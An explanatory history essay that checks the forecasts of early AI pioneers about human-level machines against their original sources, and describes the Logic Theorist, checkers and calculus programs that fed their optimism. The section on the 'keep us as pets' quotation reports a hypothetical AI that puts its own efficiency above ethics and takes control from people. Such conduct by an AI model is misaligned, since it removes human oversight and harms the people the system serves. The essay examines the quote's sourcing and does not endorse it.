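# Early AI pioneers' forecasts of machine intelligence and their proposals to replace the human brain

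## Who were the pioneers, and what were they forecasting?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do. Between about 1950 and the mid-1990s, several of its founders predicted that machines would equal human thought and then surpass it, often within a few decades. Some of them, above all Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, also proposed that people should replace their biological brains with machines.

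These forecasts usually concerned a human-level machine, meaning one that can do about the full range of intellectual tasks a person can. Some were narrower. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and a machine that could only play chess would have proved him right. His prediction was a dated forecast, meaning that it named an outcome and a time, so anyone could check it later. Many of the pioneers' other remarks about the future were less specific.

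### The seven forecasters

Alan Turing (1912–1954) was a British mathematician who in 1936 described a single theoretical machine that could carry out any calculation a person could spell out step by step. His forecasts come from "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which he published in 1950 while working at the University of Manchester, and from talks he gave over the next two years. I. J. Good (1916–2009), a mathematician who worked with Turing on German ciphers during the war and later became a professor of statistics at Virginia Tech, published forecasts between 1959 and 1970. He introduced the term "ultraintelligent machine" for a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.

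Simon (1916–2001) came to computers from political science. He had studied how limits on information and calculation constrain managers' decisions, and from 1949 he taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, now Carnegie Mellon University. The IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon* lists major awards in psychology, economics, management science and computer science, including the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics. His closest collaborator was Allen Newell (1927–1992), a physics graduate who left a doctorate in mathematics at Princeton after one year and joined the RAND Corporation, a think tank in Santa Monica. According to Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), Newell went to a talk on pattern recognition in November 1954 and came out wanting to spend all his energy on programming computers to think. He moved to Carnegie the next year to work with Simon. Simon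 gave the 1957 talk that contains their best-known predictions, the two men published it together in 1958, and Simon made more predictions in 1960.

Minsky (1927–2016) trained in mathematics and built a machine that simulated learning in a network of nerve cells before taking up a fellowship at Harvard. He later founded the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and he made forecasts from 1961 into the 1990s. John McCarthy (1927–2011) gave the field its name. In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, he traced his interest to a symposium at Caltech in September 1948, where the speakers compared the computer with the brain, though in rather theoretical terms. He developed Lisp, for decades the standard programming language of AI, and set up Stanford's AI project in 1963. His surviving estimates of when thinking machines would arrive date mainly from the late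 1970s.

Moravec (born 1948) belongs to the next generation. He built a camera-guided robot cart as a doctoral student at Stanford, spent his career at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, and wrote *Mind Children* (1988). He used the title phrase for intelligent machines, which he saw as humanity's descendants. His forecasts date from the mid-1970s to the late 1990s.

### The Dartmouth workshop

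Four of the field's early researchers set out their program in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). McCarthy was then an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth. He and Minsky wrote the proposal with Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had founded information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, an IBM manager who had helped design the company's first large scientific computer. They asked for ten men to work for two months in the summer of 1956.

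The study was to rest on the conjecture that people can "in principle" describe every feature of intelligence so exactly that a machine could simulate it. The four men wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves, among other things. They wrote that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" if the right group worked on it together for a summer. This was optimistic, certainly for ten people and two months, but they predicted only progress and gave no date for a human-level machine. Retellings sometimes turn the forecast into a promise to solve the whole problem in one summer.

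They conceded that existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity". They thought the main problem was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of existing machines. Moravec later came close to the opposite view, that the main obstacle was a lack of machine capacity.

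The workshop was less coordinated than planned. Ray Solomonoff, who attended, recalled in a 2006 interview that McCarthy had expected everyone to work together (quoted by Judith Hertog in *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine*). Moor (2006) writes in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* that participants instead arrived at different times, worked on their own projects and reached no agreement on a general theory. In Moor's view, they shared a conviction that computers could perform intelligent tasks, and this conviction launched the field.

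Hertog adds that AI lost its credibility and funding when the workshop failed to deliver, which compresses the history a good deal. Muehlhauser (2016), who read the original texts of early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, places the peak of enthusiasm between 1956 and 1973. Some of the histories he consulted date the first "AI winter", when disappointed funders cut their support, to about 1973, seventeen years after the workshop. Most of the famous predictions were made in between.

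### The computers of the time

The IBM 704, introduced in 1954, was among the most powerful computers available to researchers, and McCarthy's group wrote the first version of Lisp for it. The machine ran on vacuum tubes and broke down about once every eight hours. The Computer History Museum's *IBM 704 Electronic Data Processing System* lists a price of $2 million and 123 customers. By comparison, the iPhone 18 Pro, which Apple (2026) announced in September, starts at $1,199.

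| | IBM 704 (1954) | iPhone 18 Pro (2026) | Phone relative to 704 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per second | up to 12,000 additions | about 2.9 trillion operations | about 240 million times |
| Working memory | 4,096 words (about 18 kilobytes) | 12 gigabytes | about 700,000 times |
| Storage | about 3.75 megabytes per reel of tape | 256 gigabytes in the cheapest model | about 68,000 reels |
| Price, ignoring inflation | $2 million | $1,199 | about 1/1,700 |

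The speed comparison overstates the phone's advantage because it uses the peak figure for the graphics processor, where hundreds of circuits do arithmetic at once. A program that had to do one addition after another would gain far less, though it would still run more than a hundred thousand times faster on the phone. The memory comparison uses the 704 as IBM first sold it; *The IBM 704 and 709 Systems*, a page on one site's machines, records that capacity later grew to 8,000 and then 32,000 words. Neither adjustment changes the overall comparison much. Hertog writes that only a few hundred computers existed in 1956 and that together they had a fraction of the power of one smartphone. The 704's speed supports this, since five hundred such machines would have done six million additions a second between them.

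The shortage of memory limited researchers' work, whatever the Dartmouth proposers thought of it. Newell designed a chess program in 1955 but could not build it because computer memories were too small. He had the same problem with a programming language that he, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw developed for their work. Newell thought its third version was the best and called it "beautiful", but they had to abandon it because it took up too much space. He recalled to Laird decades later that the machine had only 4,000 words of memory.

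### Symbols and search

In the 1950s, people mostly used computers to process numbers. Newell and Shaw learned that computers could do more when they had to produce imitation radar maps for a mock air-defense station at RAND. They programmed a calculator to work out where the blips should go and an ordinary office printer to mark them on paper. The calculator was using rules to move marks that stood for aircraft. Simon, who came to the laboratory as a consultant in 1952, also concluded from the program that a computer can handle any kind of symbol, including those that stand for words, chess pieces or statements in logic.

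This idea became symbolic AI, in which a programmer represents a problem in symbols and writes explicit rules for manipulating them. Today's leading systems instead learn from large amounts of data. The Dartmouth proposal covered both approaches. One of its seven topics was networks of artificial neurons, which Minsky and Rochester had each worked on. But symbolic programs dominated the field when the pioneers made their boldest forecasts.

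A program that manipulates symbols by rules usually has many legal steps to choose from at each point, so the rules alone do not solve a problem. The Dartmouth proposal dismissed trying every possibility as inefficient. In chess, for example, a typical position allows about 30 moves, so three moves by each side can unfold in 30 to the sixth power, or 729 million, ways. If the IBM 704 had needed only one addition to judge each of them, the job would have taken about 17 hours, and the machine would have been expected to fail twice in that time. Looking one move further ahead for each side multiplies the work by 900 and increases the time to about 21 months. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion, and faster computers only delay the point at which the search becomes impractical.

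Simon, Newell and Shaw's answer was heuristic search. As Laird and Rosenbloom describe it, the program starts from a state, such as a position on the board or a statement in logic, and applies operators that turn one state into another. When several operators apply, the program chooses among them using heuristics, which are rules of thumb like those people use. A chess player might look at captures and checks first and ignore any move that gives away the queen. Such a rule makes the search manageable and is usually right, but a program that follows it will miss the occasional win that requires giving away the queen. The three men first got this method to work in the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic, and its success did much to raise their expectations.

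### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The pioneers' views include at least four claims: that machine thought is possible, that it will arrive by some date, that machines will then surpass people, and that people should replace their own brains with machines. People who quote the pioneers often treat these claims as a single view, but each needs its own evidence, and someone can accept one and doubt or ignore the rest.

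The Dartmouth conjecture is only that machine intelligence is possible, not that it will arrive by a certain date. McCarthy held much the same view two decades later, when the optimism of the 1960s had faded. In a 1977 interview that Muehlhauser tracked down, he said that progress would need conceptual breakthroughs and that he expected it to take "five to 500 years". This is hardly a forecast, since he was confident that it could be done but had almost no idea when. No missed deadline could refute that view. A critic would have to show that some part of thought is beyond any machine.

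To put a date on machine thought, a forecaster also needs some idea of how much work remains and how fast it is going. The forecaster need not believe that machines will overtake people, as Simon's 1960 forecast shows. He wrote that machines would be technically capable, within twenty years, of any work a person can do. In the same passage he described a future in which people still had jobs, especially those that involve rough physical surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, or dealing with others face to face. His reason was comparative advantage, the economists' principle that each party should do what it is relatively best at, even if the other party is better at everything. His argument would therefore hold even if machines were better than people at everything, but he did not predict that they would be. For the same reason, Muehlhauser thinks it unclear whether Simon had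 a human-level machine in mind.

Good argued that once a machine can design machines well enough, it can design a better one, which can do the same again, leading to an "intelligence explosion" in which machines surpass people. This conditional argument hardly depends on when the explosion happens, and he kept to it as his dates slipped. In 1962 he guessed that it would all happen in 1978; by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. In 1959 he pictured people handing over the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer having to work, which would not require people to become machines themselves.

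Brain replacement is a different sort of claim because it concerns what people should do as well as what will happen. Minsky was enthusiastic about it. The science journalist John Horgan, who interviewed him for a 1993 profile, found him more animated about converting human minds into digital form than about what superintelligent machines might do. Minsky said that with a backup copy of himself, he could risk things he considered dangerous to the brain, such as taking LSD or adopting a religion. He also believed that machines would soon be much smarter than people, but wanting a backup does not depend on that belief. Someone who expected machines never to exceed human intelligence could still want an artificial brain because it would last longer or because a surgeon could repair it, without having any opinion about when one will be available. Such a person would only have to believe that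 machine thought is possible, since a replacement brain that could not think would be useless.

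## What did they predict, and are the famous quotations accurate?

Most of the famous quotations are genuine, but people tend to repeat them without the conditions originally attached, and two of the most extreme are poorly sourced. Muehlhauser often found discrepancies between the original texts and later accounts.

### Turing in 1950 and 1952

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with the imitation game. In the first version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper he gave the woman's part to a man, so that the interrogator has to tell a computer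 from a human being. Because the messages are typed, the machine doesn't need a human face or voice. It may also bluff. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player takes about thirty seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets the answer wrong by 100.

Turing believed that in about fifty years programmers could make a computer play this game so well that, after five minutes of questions, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly. The machine would therefore fool at least three interrogators in ten, compared with five in ten if they all guessed. He said it would need about a billion binary digits of memory (125 megabytes), some 6,000 times the capacity he gave for the Manchester computer of 1950.

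Retellings often shorten Turing's prediction to the claim that a machine would pass the "Turing test" by 2000. Turing's own standard of success was stricter. He asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often with the machine as they are when a man imitates a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing a 2004 reprint of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), points out that the man-and-woman game is therefore part of the scoring. The 70 per cent figure describes how far Turing expected programmers to get by about 2000, and he never called it a pass mark. He also accepted that a machine might think so differently from a person that an interrogator would spot it. Copeland takes this as proof that Turing meant success in the game as a criterion for thinking, not a definition of it.

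Turing also forecast in the paper that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He presented both forecasts as beliefs, and wrote that conjectures do no harm as long as the writer clearly distinguishes them from proved facts.

Turing gave a much later date in January 1952, in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. He said it would be "at least 100 years", so 2052 at the earliest, before a machine stood any chance with, in Newman's phrase, "no questions barred". The four men read from a script they had revised beforehand, Turing more heavily than the others, so the figure was probably deliberate. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot describes the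 program in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

The two dates need not conflict, since fooling three in ten average questioners for five minutes is a modest achievement. But the 1950 rules did not bar any questions either, so the phrase "no questions barred" cannot explain the whole gap. In 1952 Turing may have been thinking of a longer interrogation by more expert questioners, or he may have become more careful. A BBC producer who met him in 1950 suspected that the paper's bad reception had made him "excessively cautious", though this was a guess about his choice of topics for a radio talk.

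### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

On November 14, 1957, Simon gave an after-dinner speech in Pittsburgh to the Operations Research Society of America, whose members used mathematics to improve how organizations run. He and Newell published the text the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They explained with a verse from Genesis that the voice was Jacob's but the hands were Esau's, meaning that Simon had given the speech but the content belonged to them both.

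The speech contained four predictions, all due by the end of 1967:

1. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

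The blog Conversable Economist, which prints long extracts from the speech, cuts the last of these predictions short at "qualitative statements". That would make the prediction almost empty, because many psychological theories already took that form in 1957.

None of the four dated predictions describes a human-level machine. The passage that comes closest follows them and has no deadline. Simon said that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Muehlhauser finds it unclear what Simon meant by this, but takes it as optimism about the next few decades because it appears right next to the dated predictions. That is a reasonable reading of Simon's mood, but it does not justify attaching the ten-year deadline to the broader claim.

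Earlier in the speech, Simon had said that programmers could already give computers intuition, insight and the ability to learn. He called these claims about the present "very strong assertions", said he could not give the detailed evidence in the speech, and warned that successful programs of this type were "still very few". He named a program that had learned to tell an O from an A, the theorem prover he had written with Newell and Shaw, and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed in the manner of Palestrina. A competent judge had told him that the music was "aesthetically interesting". On chess, he claimed only that several machines knew the rudiments, though he predicted that a computer would win the world title within ten years.

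### Good's moving date

Good usually stated how uncertain he was. In a 1959 report that Muehlhauser quotes, he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989 around a central guess of 1979. This estimate applied only if someone built such a brain within a century, which Good thought more likely than not. He therefore left a real chance that none would exist even in 2059.

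Three years later, Good wrote that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then build one with the potential of a human baby at many times the cost, and one with the potential of the baby Newton for a little more. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed, "for what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978. He put the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million, with a range of $50 million to $5 billion.

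In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) added that designers would first need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, or both. He still considered it "more probable than not" that such a machine would exist before the end of the century. This was less specific than his 1962 guess of 1978, but consistent with it. In 1970 he gave a clearly later estimate of 1994, plus or minus ten years. His central date was now 16 years later than in 1962, and the expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24. The comparison is a little rough because the 1962 guess was for a machine that people could educate and then ask to design a better one, while the 1970 estimate was for an ultraintelligent machine.

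### "Any work that a man can do"

In his best-known sentence, written in 1960, Simon predicted that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", which meant by 1980. A 1965 book reprinted the text, and many people date the prediction from that reprint, which moves the deadline to 1985. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says he predicted this would happen "by 1985". It also omits the words "within twenty years" from the quotation without an ellipsis.

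In the passage that Muehlhauser reprints, Simon used the doctrine of comparative advantage to work out which jobs people would still have in 1980. Readers who see the sentence alone usually take it to mean that machines would soon replace everybody. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or dig two trenches, while a person can process ten invoices or dig one trench. The machine is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to dig a trench it could process 50 invoices, while the person could process only ten in the time they take to dig one. As long as the firm has fewer machine-hours than it could use, it gets more done by having the person dig trenches and the machine process invoices.

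Simon applied this to whole occupations and called the result "armchair analysis". He predicted that people would keep their greatest relative advantage in certain manual and service jobs and in "some kinds of nonprogrammed problem solving", meaning work on problems that have no set procedure. They would do somewhat less of an organization's daily work and spend more time maintaining the system that did it.

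The context clearly shows that Simon was not predicting universal unemployment. It is harder to decide whether it also weakens his technical claim, as Muehlhauser suspects. The item about problem solving gives Muehlhauser some support, because it suggests that Simon expected machines to remain relatively weak at it. But a machine can be relatively weak at a task and still do it faster than a person, as the machine in the trench example does with digging. Simon also separated ability from employment. He began one sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically", and the phrase "any work" is in the first. Taken literally, his words mean that by 1980 machines would be able to do every human job, but employers would not use them for every one.

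### Minsky and McCarthy in the 1960s

In 1961 Minsky wrote that he was "very optimistic" about the eventual outcome of work on machine problem solving. "Within our lifetime," he continued, "machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He believed Simon and his colleagues shared this view. The word "may" makes the prediction hard to refute, and "within our lifetime" is not a precise deadline. Minsky was 33 at the time and died in 2016, so the most literal reading gives a deadline of 55 years.

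His other claims from that year were similarly open-ended. At a panel discussion, he said it was still possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. He was more willing to bet that the same machine could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, but he gave no date for either.

Minsky was firmer in 1967, when he wrote that he was convinced "few compartments of intellect" would still be beyond machines within a generation. He added that researchers would by then have "substantially solved" the problem of artificial intelligence. This is the strongest forecast that is certainly his. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. "Few" and "substantially" allow for some remaining human strengths, but the forecast is still not cautious. By 1982, according to American Heritage,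 he was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

The evidence of what McCarthy predicted in this period is second-hand. Moravec said in 1988 that the project McCarthy set up at Stanford in 1963 had aimed to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years, a goal he called "then-plausible". Moravec knew the laboratory well, but he was 14 or 15 in 1963 and was describing its aims 25 years later. McCarthy may also have set the goal without expecting to reach it on time. In 2006 McCarthy said that the Dartmouth workshop had disappointed him mainly because AI was "harder than we thought". Muehlhauser guesses from Moravec's and McCarthy's remarks that McCarthy's early expectations were close to those of Simon and Minsky.

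McCarthy's later estimate of "five to 500 years" is better supported, because a 1977 article quotes him directly. In it, he said the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. A 1978 article attributes the same range to him, but for domestic robots alone. By 1981, Minsky was quoting the estimate as "four to 400 years".

### The *Life* magazine quotation

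The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky appeared in *Life* magazine on November 20, 1970. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) wrote that Minsky had recently told him "with quiet certitude" that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years, or between 1973 and 1978. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself, reach genius level within a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months later. Darrach said he checked this with other researchers and that many found the timetable somewhat wishful. "Give us 15 years" was a common reply.

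Minsky rejected the quotation as soon as he saw it. The historian Daniel Crevier writes that he "vehemently denied" making the statement and issued a letter denouncing the article. Pamela McCorduck, also a historian of the field, mentions a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the quotation was "made up". The Los Angeles Times (1997) nevertheless repeated it that January as something he had told *Life*.

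There are good reasons to distrust the article. Its subject was Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute in California. Darrach described following the robot down a corridor at about four miles an hour as it looked into one room after another, then watching it push a ramp up to a platform, climb the ramp and shove a block off the platform. But Bert Raphael, one of the three project leaders named in the article, told McCorduck that his team had been switching computer systems throughout Darrach's visit and "never demonstrated anything for him". He added that many of the direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context".

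Other mistakes are easy to check. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that a suitably equipped Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, laying planks across crevices. According to Crevier, the robot could barely navigate a straight corridor.

Minsky may still have said the words. A reporter who gets Turing's first name wrong can still take down an interview correctly, and Raphael's strongest evidence concerns Darrach's visit to Raphael's own laboratory, across the country from Minsky's. But Minsky protested in 1970, before the forecast could fail, so he was not trying to escape a missed deadline. A list of his predictions should include the quotation only if it also mentions the dispute.

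The denial is weaker evidence of what Minsky believed at the time. He could have rejected "three to eight years" and still expected a human-level machine in fifteen, and only three years earlier he had written "within a generation". In the 1997 interview, he said he had believed in "realism" and cited McCarthy's range of four to four hundred years. But he was recalling his views from 27 years earlier, and Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky using the range before 1981. The long rebuttal would be the best evidence of his views in 1970, but in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy.

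### "Keep us as pets"

Darrach's article also contains the line about pets. As he printed it, Minsky was discussing a computer that ran the economy or the nuclear defenses and came to value its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. Once computers had control, people might never get it back and would survive only "at their sufferance". The quotation ends, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." This is a warning about what might follow a loss of control, and it doesn't include a date for when that would happen. The only source for it is Darrach's article, whose quotations Minsky disowned.

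American Heritage gives a harsher version, in which Minsky declares in 1967, "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets", directly after his genuine sentence about a generation. The article is dated 2024 but describes Microsoft's cartoon Office Assistant as a current product, so the wording is probably about 25 years old. This version adds a deadline and rules out the outcome that the *Life* quotation presents as lucky, in which computers keep us as pets. It also fits poorly with the sentence before it, because Minsky would have been predicting that AI would take a generation to succeed but that computers would refuse to keep us even as pets within ten years. American Heritage cites no source, and the ten-year version remains untraced. Someone may have garbled the *Life* quotation and given it the wrong year.

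### The forecasts by date

| Forecast | Year made | Year due | Strength of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing: a computer fools three average interrogators in ten after five minutes | 1950 | About 2000 | Strong: his own paper |
| Turing: a machine stands a chance with "no questions barred" | 1952 | 2052 or later | Strong: surviving broadcast script |
| Simon and Newell: chess title, new theorem, admired music, psychology as programs | 1957 | 1967 | Strong: published speech |
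| Simon and Newell: machines handle the mind's full range of problems | 1957 | None given | Strong: same speech |
| Good: a really useful artificial brain | 1959 | About 1979 (1972–1989) | Strong: his own report |
| Simon: machines capable of any human work | 1960 | 1980 | Strong, but often dated 1965 |
| Minsky: machines "may" surpass people | 1961 | "Within our lifetime" | Strong: his own words |
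| Good: a machine able to design better ones, then rapid progress | 1962 | 1978 | Strong: his own text |
| McCarthy: a fully intelligent machine, as a goal | 1963 | About 1973 | Weak: Moravec's account from 1988 |
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 1965 | By 2000 | Strong: his own article |
| Minsky: AI "substantially solved" | 1967 | About 1992–1997 | Strong: his own text |
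| Attributed to Minsky: computers "won't even keep us as pets" | 1967, supposedly | 1977 | None: untraced |
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine | 1970 | 1994, give or take ten years | Strong: his own text |
| Attributed to Minsky: a machine with average human intelligence | 1970 | 1973–1978 | Disputed: he denied it at once |
| McCarthy: "five to 500 years" | 1977 | 1982–2477 | Fair: direct quotation in the press |

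## Why did they expect thinking machines so soon?

Simon made his ten-year predictions fifteen months after the program he had written with Newell and Shaw first proved a theorem on a computer. The reasoning behind the predictions was better than the predictions' reputation suggests. The brain is a physical system, so thinking must consist of physical steps. A program built from very simple steps had found proofs that seemed to require insight, apparently much as a person would. If insight was no more than this, researchers only had to write similar programs for other subjects, and ten or twenty years looked like plenty of time.

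Most of this is reasonable. The last step is weak because it assumes that a method that works on small, tidy problems will keep working on larger, messier ones.

### The Logic Theorist

Newell, Shaw and Simon first tried to write a program for geometry. They switched to logic partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from a few logical axioms. Simon worked through the program by hand on December 15, 1955, and *In Pursuit of Mind* dates the program's first proof on a computer to August 9, 1956.

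A proof in logic is a series of statements, each of which is an axiom, an already proved theorem or a consequence of earlier statements. The rules of logic determine which steps are legal, but not which are useful. The Logic Theorist therefore worked backward from the statement it had to prove, looking for something it already had that would lead there. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, illustrated this with the theorem "p implies p", which means that if a statement is true, then it is true:

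1. The program first looked for a stored theorem that would turn into "p implies p" if it substituted other symbols for the variables. It found none.
2. It then looked for a theorem of the form "A implies (p implies p)", because proving A would then be enough. It had "p implies (q or p)", and putting "not-p" in place of q gave "p implies (not-p or p)". In *Principia*, "not-p or p" is the definition of "p implies p", so the program now had "p implies (p implies p)". All it needed was a proof of p. But p can stand for any statement, including a false one, so this was a dead end.
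3. Later it tried to build a chain. It had already proved "p implies (p or p)". If "(p or p) implies p" was also true, the two would join to give "p implies p".
4. It took "(p or p) implies p" as a new problem, went back to substitution, and found that this was one of the axioms. The proof was complete.

The program avoided most of the work by skipping unpromising theorems. Before trying a substitution, it compared the general form of each stored theorem with that of the problem, for example by counting the variables, and then tried only about one theorem in ten. The three men estimated that their best method of exhaustive search would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to find proofs that the Logic Theorist found in minutes.

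Newell, Simon and Shaw gave the Logic Theorist the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia*, in order, and let it use each theorem it proved to prove later ones. It proved 38 of them, or 73 percent, on a computer that did about 15,000 operations a second. About half the proofs took less than a minute, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took between 15 and 45. It found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. But it failed on the other 14 theorems, and Newell, Simon and Shaw compared the difficulty of such problems to high school geometry, so the same page's claim that it could prove theorems as well as a talented mathematician is too generous.

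### Other programs that worked

All the Logic Theorist's methods were specific to logic. The three men designed their next program, the General Problem Solver, to work on many kinds of problem, and described it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958). It used means-ends analysis, in which a program compares its current state with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks up an operation that reduces differences of that type. For example, to turn "(not-p implies q) and r" into "r and (q or p)", it first swaps the two halves, which are in the wrong order. One half still contains "implies" where the goal has "or", so it applies the rule that rewrites "not-p implies q" as "p or q". A final swap gives "q or p". If an operation can't be applied yet, the program sets a subgoal of making it applicable. This procedure is quite general, but a person still had to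 supply the operations and the list of differences for each new subject.

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play checkers. It looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position by adding up weighted features of the board. It assumed that the opponent would always choose the reply that scored worst for the program. To improve the weights, Samuel had two copies play each other. One adjusted its weights after every move while the other kept them fixed, and if the first copy won, the second took over its weights. Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a program could learn in eight or ten hours of machine time to play better than its author, starting with the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter. According to notes on Samuel's paper, good amateurs called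 the program "tricky but beatable".

In 1961 James Slagle, a doctoral student of Minsky's at MIT, completed SAINT, a program that solved integration problems in calculus. To integrate 2x cos(x²), for example, a student can replace x² with u. The problem becomes the integral of cos u, which any table of integrals gives as sin u, so the answer is sin(x²). The hard part is finding the right replacement, and SAINT used rules of thumb to search through the possibilities. Slagle compared its behavior to that of freshman calculus students.

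By the early 1960s, programs could prove theorems in logic, solve calculus problems and play checkers, all of which people found difficult. Samuel's checkers result was especially encouraging because it suggested that a program could outperform its programmer.

### What the pioneers inferred

Newell and his colleagues concluded that people also solve problems by heuristic search. Their evidence was that the Logic Theorist behaved like a person in several ways. For example, it failed to prove theorem 2.12 from the axioms alone but succeeded when they added one earlier theorem as a hint. They also argued that any mechanisms that can produce a behavior should be taken seriously as an explanation of it, especially when nobody has a working alternative. They knew the standard objection, that two systems can do the same thing in different ways, and called it a useful caution. But they had not yet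 compared the program in detail with human subjects or fitted it to human data. They had shown that search was one way to solve such problems, and it was a plausible guess that people solved them that way too.

The idea was influential. The citation for Newell and Simon's 1975 ACM Turing Award, computing's highest honor, credits them as principal instigators of the idea that a symbol system can describe human thought. A later calculus program suggests, however, that search was less important to skill than they believed. For his 1967 MIT thesis, *Symbolic Integration*, Joel Moses wrote a successor to SAINT, modeled on an expert instead of a freshman, and replaced the heuristic search with a purely algorithmic method. The new program solved all but two of the problems SAINT had solved and ran 100 to 1,000 times faster. Some of that gain may have come from better equipment, but an expert in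 calculus evidently knows what to do in many cases where a beginner has to search.

Simon and Newell also inferred that the method would extend to ill-structured problems. In extracts from their 1957 speech printed by Conversable Economist, they say a problem can be ill-structured because its variables are words or symbols instead of numbers, its goal is vague, or nobody has a practical procedure for solving it. For instance, an executive drafting a sick-leave policy has to choose words. They thought most of the important decisions executives face were closer to ill-structured problems than to well-structured ones, and that computers were beginning to solve ill-structured problems.

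The Logic Theorist supported only part of that claim. It worked with symbols and without a practical exhaustive method, but its goal was clear, because it could always check whether a line of symbols matched an axiom. Nobody could write a comparable test for a good sick-leave policy or for a good school system, one of their own examples of a vague goal. The program therefore gave no evidence about problems with vague goals, which were probably the hardest ill-structured problems.

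### Chess as a stand-in for intelligence

Newell chose chess for his first attempt at a thinking program because people regarded it as a difficult form of thought. It was also practical, because the rules are exact and a researcher can measure progress by playing the program against people of different strengths. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, conceded that the problem was perhaps of no practical importance but thought it theoretically interesting. He distinguished programs that examine every move to a fixed depth from programs that examine only the promising ones. The selective kind looked more like human thought, so a strong one would have been evidence that its designers understood something about thinking.

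The pioneers expected this understanding to carry over to other subjects. Newell and his colleagues wrote that a person's program for solving mathematical problems would be similar in many respects to the same person's program for choosing a chess move. If so, a machine that played chess like a champion would already have much of what it needed for mathematics.

That may be true of people, who have to use the same brain for both, but a chess program needs only what wins at chess. It can rely on fast calculation that would be useless for running a school. McCarthy made a related point when he looked back at the Dartmouth workshop, in a passage quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*. He said chess programs had some human abilities but relied on the game's limited branching, meaning the fairly small number of moves worth considering at each turn.

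Early chess results were not good evidence for quick success either. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a chess program in 1957 and 1958, around the time of the prediction, and *In Pursuit of Mind* says it "never did remarkably well".

Checkers seemed to be going better. In 1962 Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. In an extract printed in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer writes that Nealey did not win the state title until 1966. Analysis by Schaeffer's own program, Chinook, later showed that the game was a draw until Nealey made an elementary blunder, and that Samuel's program then also blundered, but Nealey failed to exploit it. Nealey won a six-game rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each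 of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel's 1967 follow-up, acknowledges that the program still could not outplay masters.

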